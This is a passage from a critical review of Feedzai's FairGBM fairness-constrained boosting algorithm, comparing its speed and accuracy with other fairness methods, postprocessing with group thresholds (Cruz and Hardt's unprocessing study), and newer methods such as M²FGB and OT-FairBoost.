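| LightGBM | 4.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| FairGBM | 9.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| RS | 37.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| GS | 43.8 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
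| EG | 99.4 | 21.7 | – | – |

The claimed tenfold speedup holds against EG but not against GS or RS. FairGBM was 4.4 times as fast as GS on ACSIncome and about six times as fast on the fraud data. It was three to four times as fast as RS.

These ratios compare equal numbers of trained models, which understates FairGBM's advantage for a user who wants only one. On ACSIncome, one EG run took almost ten hours and produced one usable classifier, whereas one FairGBM model took about six minutes. But FairGBM needs a hyperparameter search to work well, so the total time for 100 models is closer to what a careful user would need.

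EG took almost 22 times as long as LightGBM, which is a little puzzling because both had a budget of 100 models. Each EG model took about an hour to train, compared with less than three minutes for LightGBM. Some of the extra time may come from fairlearn's implementation, in which case a better-engineered EG would narrow the gap.

FairGBM takes about twice as long as plain LightGBM. Feedzai attributes this to computing the proxy gradients and updating the multipliers in every round. Its conclusion that FairGBM needs no "significant extra computational resources" is therefore true only compared with other fairness methods. Still, doubling the length of a one- or two-hour job is unlikely to stop a bank from using FairGBM. Feedzai reports run times only for ACSIncome and fraud, because it ran the later census tasks in parallel on a cluster to meet the review deadline.

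### Comparisons the experiments left out

The biggest omission is postprocessing. A bank could take the LightGBM model that catches 67.3% of fraud and, without retraining it, set a separate threshold for each age group to equalize the groups' FPRs on the validation month. If this reduced the share of fraud caught by less than the 0.7 points FairGBM loses, there would be little reason to use FairGBM wherever the bank may legally use age in its decisions.

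Feedzai compared FairGBM with constrained optimization methods but not with postprocessing, which it argues against elsewhere in the paper. It objects that postprocessing requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time, and it cites earlier work in which postprocessing lost more performance than in-processing. These experiments could have tested the claim about performance on boosted trees, as later studies did.

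Other methods designed for boosting are missing too. Feedzai left out AdaFair because AdaFair only covers equalized odds, which none of the experiments used. But the paper also cites, and doesn't test, Grari and colleagues' adversarial boosting and FairXGBoost, a 2020 method from Srinivasan Ravichandran and colleagues that adds a fairness penalty to XGBoost. Both are more similar to FairGBM than EG or GS are, so the results don't show whether Lagrange multipliers work better than a simple penalty.

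EG may have been at a disadvantage. Feedzai limited it to ten iterations per run, instead of the package's default of 50, to keep the budgets equal. With only ten finished classifiers, there were also far fewer candidates to select from than for FairGBM. More iterations might have made EG fairer on ACSIncome, but would have made it even slower.

Feedzai excluded EG from the fraud test mainly because its yes-or-no outputs cannot be adjusted to a 5% FPR. Averaging the votes of EG's models would have given a rough score to threshold, although EG's fairness guarantee would not cover the result. Feedzai's earlier paper *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* tested EG on account opening fraud as one of the model types that Fairband could choose from, and LightGBM models beat it on both fairness and accuracy. EG might well have done badly in the FairGBM fraud test too, but the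 earlier experiment had a different set-up and did not include FairGBM.

All six tasks compare two groups, though many real applications need to compare more. With several groups, the worst-off one can change from round to round, and the extra factor in the paper's gradient formula would no longer equal 1. The experiments don't test how either change affects FairGBM.

The fraud data are private, so outsiders can't retrain the models or try another method on the same applications. They can check the calculations, because Feedzai published its hyperparameter settings and result files. The strongest evidence for FairGBM in its intended use comes from the company that sells the product, which tested it on one month of data from one bank.

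## Later tests by other studies, and use of the software

Feedzai's paper did not compare FairGBM with postprocessing. Its first author, André Cruz, by then at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, published that comparison about a year later with Moritz Hardt. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared group-specific thresholds, a form of postprocessing, with FairGBM and four other fairness methods, and the thresholds matched or beat all of them. Hardt had an obvious interest in that result because he had helped introduce postprocessing for equalized odds in 2016, but Cruz had an interest in FairGBM doing better.

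### How unprocessing makes models comparable

Hundreds of papers since 2016 had claimed to improve on postprocessing. Cruz and Hardt think two mistakes distorted many of these papers' comparisons. Researchers usually postprocessed a model until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, but allowed their own method a small gap. A looser constraint reduces accuracy less, so the new method looked better than it was. Researchers also compared methods that started from different underlying models, so a method could score higher just because its underlying model was better.

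The second problem may have affected FairGBM's own results. LightGBM looked weak on the census employment task, as it did on public insurance. On the employment task at α = 0.75, Feedzai reported 82.2% accuracy for LightGBM and 83.1% for FairGBM.

Unprocessing avoids both problems. In an invented example, an ordinary model A has 82% accuracy and a 20-point gap between groups, while a fairness-trained model B has 80% accuracy and a 5-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. To unprocess B, a researcher drops the fairness requirement and gives each group whichever threshold makes B most accurate. If B then reaches only 81% accuracy, its scores are slightly less informative than A's, and A should be at least as accurate as B once the researcher sets A's thresholds to allow the same 5-point gap.

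On each dataset, the full procedure had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. Unprocess all of them on validation data.
3. Pick the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Postprocess that model to every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, from zero up to the gap it has when unprocessed.
5. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

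The gap here is the largest difference between any two groups in either FPR or TPR. Step 4 requires partly closing this gap, and popular fairness packages had no method for doing that. Cruz and Hardt wrote the problem as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that software solves quickly, and released their method as the error-parity package.

### What 11,000 models showed

The study covered 20 pairings of model type and fairness method. Four had no fairness method: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Eight combined each of these model types with each of two preprocessing methods, four used EG, three used GS, and the last was FairGBM. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models for each pairing, with random hyperparameters.

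They repeated this in 11 scenarios. Five used the same census tasks as the FairGBM paper, but with four racial groups instead of two sexes, and with equalized odds instead of equal FNRs. Five more kept only the two largest groups, white and Black people. The last used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, with three ethnic groups, to predict who would use medical services heavily.

Among methods built on boosted trees, FairGBM and EG offered the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and each beat the other in some cases. The two preprocessing methods did poorly, and one of them gained fairness only by losing a lot of accuracy. FairGBM also added relatively little to the training time of an ordinary boosted model, whereas EG and GS took ten to a hundred times as long, which supports Feedzai's claim about speed.

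But postprocessing the single most accurate model did at least as well as every other model, within 95% confidence intervals, at every size of gap and in all 11 scenarios. A fairness-trained model could still have been slightly better in places. The medical survey is the weakest confirmation because it had only about 23,000 training rows and wide confidence intervals.

The extra factor in FairGBM's published gradient formula may have hurt its results with four groups, but not with two, where postprocessing still matched or beat it. However, two of the two-group scenarios, the employment and house-move tasks, were very easy because even the most accurate model had a gap between groups of less than one percentage point, which left almost nothing to correct. On ACSIncome, the gap was 16 points with two groups and 38 with four.

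Cruz and Hardt advise taking the best available unconstrained model and setting a threshold for each group. They tested something slightly different on three of the five main census tasks, where their most accurate model came from a fairness method whose constraint they had then undone. This was a preprocessing method on commuting time and employment, and GS on house moves. They suggest that the extra computation in some fairness methods may have helped accuracy. A bank that trained only ordinary LightGBM models might therefore do worse than the study's postprocessing results, though probably not by much. On ACSIncome, the EG and FairGBM models overlapped with ordinary ones after unprocessing, so the scores from all three were about equally informative.

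The study also tested only five fairness methods, partly because few others had ready-to-use code. It provides strong evidence about FairGBM, EG and GS on large census datasets, but weaker evidence about the hundreds of methods it left out.

### Why thresholds do so well, and when they fail

Cruz and Hardt explain the result with a theorem from Hardt's 2016 paper with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. A score is Bayes optimal if it equals the true probability of a positive outcome given the features. If a model's scores are close to Bayes optimal in squared error, postprocessing them does nearly as well as any method can under equalized odds. Such scores already contain nearly all the useful information in the features, so training under a constraint can add little. Boosted trees probably come close to this on large tabular datasets.

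Blake Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that postprocessing can fail when its conditions don't hold. In an invented example of this, groups A and B are the same size, 75% of A and 25% of B are positive, and the model can use only one feature. If it uses group membership, it predicts positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in B, which gives 75% accuracy. Another feature gives 74% accuracy and has the same error rates in both groups.

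Ordinary training picks group membership because it is slightly more accurate than the other feature. Everyone in a group then has the same score, so no threshold can separate positives from negatives within the group. Satisfying equalized odds then lowers accuracy to 50%. Training with that constraint would have picked the other feature and kept accuracy at 74%.

A boosted model with hundreds of trees would use both features and avoid this failure. Cruz and Hardt did not find it in any of their 11,000 models, but they note that models trained on small datasets may have scores further from the ideal.

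Postprocessing has another drawback when a bank wants exact equalized odds, because there may be no pair of thresholds at which both the FPR and the TPR match across groups. The standard solution makes some decisions at random, which worsens predictions for the groups that the model predicts best. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a five-point gap removed the need for randomness. A bank that wants to equalize only the FPR, as in Feedzai's fraud test, can use one fixed threshold per group.

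### When FairGBM may still be useful

FairGBM still has the advantage of not needing each applicant's group at decision time. If the bank can't use the group at that point, it can't set a separate threshold for each group, and Cruz and Hardt's results for thresholds no longer settle which method is best. The remaining alternatives to FairGBM are other in-processing methods, and FairGBM was one of the two best of these in their study.

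Discrimination law may put a lender in this position. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds including race and sex, and a different cut-off for women is different treatment on its face. It is less clear how a court would view FairGBM, which also uses group membership, but earlier, during training. European law is unclear too. Resch (2025), in *Towards Fair AI Systems*, a master's thesis from TU Wien, points out that EU data-protection law and the AI Act prohibit discrimination without defining precisely what it means for an algorithm to discriminate.

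This advantage disappears if the sensitive attribute is also one of the model's features, because the bank then needs it for every prediction. The census data includes race as a feature. To show what FairGBM offers a lender that can't use race, a study would have to remove race from the features and measure how much of the gap FairGBM still closes through correlated features such as income. I expect it would close less of the gap than it does with race included.

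Cruz and Hardt didn't test Feedzai's fraud setting either. They measured accuracy instead of TPR at a fixed FPR. Scores may also be further from optimal in fraud detection than on census data, because frauds are so rare and tactics keep changing. But equalizing FPRs requires good estimates only for legitimate applicants, and Feedzai's bank had tens of thousands of those every month, so thresholds could work well there. Outsiders could make the comparison using Feedzai's public Bank Account Fraud dataset.

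Work on lending data has started to appear, but it doesn't fill this gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies a single postprocessing method to eight evaluations, including Lending Club loans and government-backed farm loans. It also cites Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, who found that results for fairness methods depended on how researchers split the data into training and test sets, which is a reason for caution about any comparison based on one split, including Feedzai's single test month.

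### Tests against newer boosting methods

Two later papers tested FairGBM against their own methods, and in both the new method came out ahead.

Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, object to the goal of closing gaps between groups, because a model can close them by making the better-off group worse off. Their method, also called M²FGB, adds the loss of the worst-off group to the ordinary loss. Like FairGBM, it updates group weights after each tree. But its weights multiply each group's own loss instead of the difference between two groups' losses, so raising a group's loss never lowers the penalty. This also avoids the non-convex constraints that undermine FairGBM's guarantee.

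The tests used four datasets: German Credit (1,000 people), COMPAS (6,000 predictions of reoffending), a Brazilian school exam (50,000 students) and ACSIncome. Each had four or eight groups, most of them defined by combinations of attributes such as race and sex. The main measures were accuracy and the true positive rate of the worst-off group. Tuning was reasonably fair to FairGBM, because the configuration in every trial was chosen from 100 random ones, which for FairGBM varied the tolerance and the multiplier learning rate as well as the usual tree settings.

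FairGBM could produce accurate models or models with a high worst-group TPR, depending on the weight given to each, but it didn't beat M²FGB on any dataset. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to help the worst-off group, though FairGBM wasn't designed to maximize that group's TPR. The measure is also flawed, because a model that predicts "positive" for everyone scores 100%. This happened on three datasets once fairness had more than half the weight, and Pereira and colleagues left those results out of their plots.

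A further test measured accuracy for the worst-off group. On ACSIncome, FairGBM scored well below plain LightGBM in both overall and worst-group accuracy. FairGBM has no constraint on group accuracy, so this test suited it even less.

FairGBM was again fast to train. Its best-performing models took 0.6 to 2.2 times as long as LightGBM's, compared with 1.7 to 4.1 times for M²FGB. Ratios below 1 are possible because the chosen models could differ in size. Pereira and colleagues note that FairGBM also benefits from being implemented in C++.

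The second paper is closer to FairGBM's purpose because it tests equalized odds directly. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to LightGBM for differences between the groups' whole score distributions. Roughly, the penalty pulls the score of a person at, for example, the 30th percentile of one group towards the score at the 30th percentile of the other. For equalized odds, it compares only people with the same true outcome. In principle, this evens out error rates at every threshold, whereas FairGBM works at one threshold.

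The test used census records for 34,003 people in Tennessee, with income above $50,000 as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. These are the results at α = 0.75, in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Method | PR AUC | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 22.7 ± 2.0 |
| GS | 77.1 ± 1.0 | 22.2 ± 3.1 |
| EG | 60.6 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 3.6 |
| FairGBM | 76.2 ± 0.7 | 9.2 ± 2.2 |
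| OT-FairBoost | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.7 |

PR AUC measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, and higher is better. FairGBM's gap was less than half of LightGBM's, and its PR AUC was about one point lower. This result, from researchers with no stake in FairGBM, broadly supports Feedzai's claim of a small loss in performance. But OT-FairBoost cut the gap to a third of FairGBM's with no measurable loss in PR AUC. EG's PR AUC is probably low because it outputs only yes or no, which ranks people poorly.

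FairGBM might have done better with more tuning. Shilova and colleagues tried 100 random configurations of each method, but they fixed the number of trees at 1,000 and varied only one FairGBM-specific setting, the multiplier learning rate. Their FairGBM models varied widely, and many showed no clear gain in either fairness or performance. Feedzai saw similar variation on its fraud data.

The paper describes postprocessing as generally worse than changing the training, but its results only weakly support this. It reports postprocessing results for demographic parity but not for equalized odds. Demographic parity, which FairGBM can't enforce, requires the model to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. On this criterion, the better of two postprocessing methods had a combined score of 80.7, against 81.4 for OT-FairBoost, a difference smaller than the spread of either result.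 The paper doesn't cite Cruz and Hardt.

### A test on an insurer's claims

Resch had no competing method to promote and used data from an Austrian insurer, which uses LightGBM to spot "explosive" motor claims. The expected cost of these claims jumps by more than €100,000 or at least tenfold within a month of the first report. Resch compared the insurer's model with FairGBM and three postprocessing methods. For the fairness analysis, Resch removed gender and nationality from the features of all the models, a situation in which FairGBM should have an advantage.

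Resch ran FairGBM with a constraint of equal FNRs across groups and a ceiling of 1% on the overall FPR. One run used the insurer's LightGBM settings, and the other followed four hours of tuning for each sensitive attribute. The tuning rewarded a high TPR and penalized any configuration in which one group's TPR was less than half of another's.

The thesis concludes that the four methods improved fairness but reduced predictive performance too severely for the insurer to use them. This conclusion covers FairGBM and postprocessing together, so it doesn't show which is better.

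The data also included too few explosive claims for a firm answer. Only 370 of about 407,000 claims were explosive, and 50 of those were in the test set. The original model caught 13 of the 23 explosive claims from men and 4 of the 10 from women, which Resch counts as discrimination against women. A single extra detection would have raised the women's TPR from 40% to 50%. No explosive claim in the test set came from a known non-Austrian, so that group had no measurable FNR. A bank with few confirmed frauds in a small group would have the same difficulty, whichever method it chose.

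### Use of the software

Researchers have used FairGBM as a benchmark, and it is also part of Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models for bias. The toolkit's Aequitas Flow component lets users compare several fairness methods on the same data. Pedro Saleiro, a co-author of FairGBM, was also first author of the original Aequitas paper, so FairGBM's inclusion in the toolkit is not independent adoption.

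Public interest in the code has been modest, with about 109 users having starred (bookmarked) the GitHub repository by mid-2026. The package supports only Linux, and the last recorded code push was in June 2024. Two years without recorded changes may not be a problem for a stable research tool, but a bank using FairGBM in production would want someone to fix bugs and keep it working with new versions of Python. Customers of Feedzai's commercial products may get that support from the company.

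In 2025 Feedzai won a place on the ESGFinTech100, a list of financial technology companies working on environmental, social and governance issues. Feedzai cited FairGBM in its announcement, but the listing recognizes the company and is not a test of the algorithm.

No bank appears to have published measured results from using FairGBM. Feedzai has said that the algorithm is available in its products, but has not said how many customers turned it on or how their fraud losses and the gaps between groups changed afterwards.
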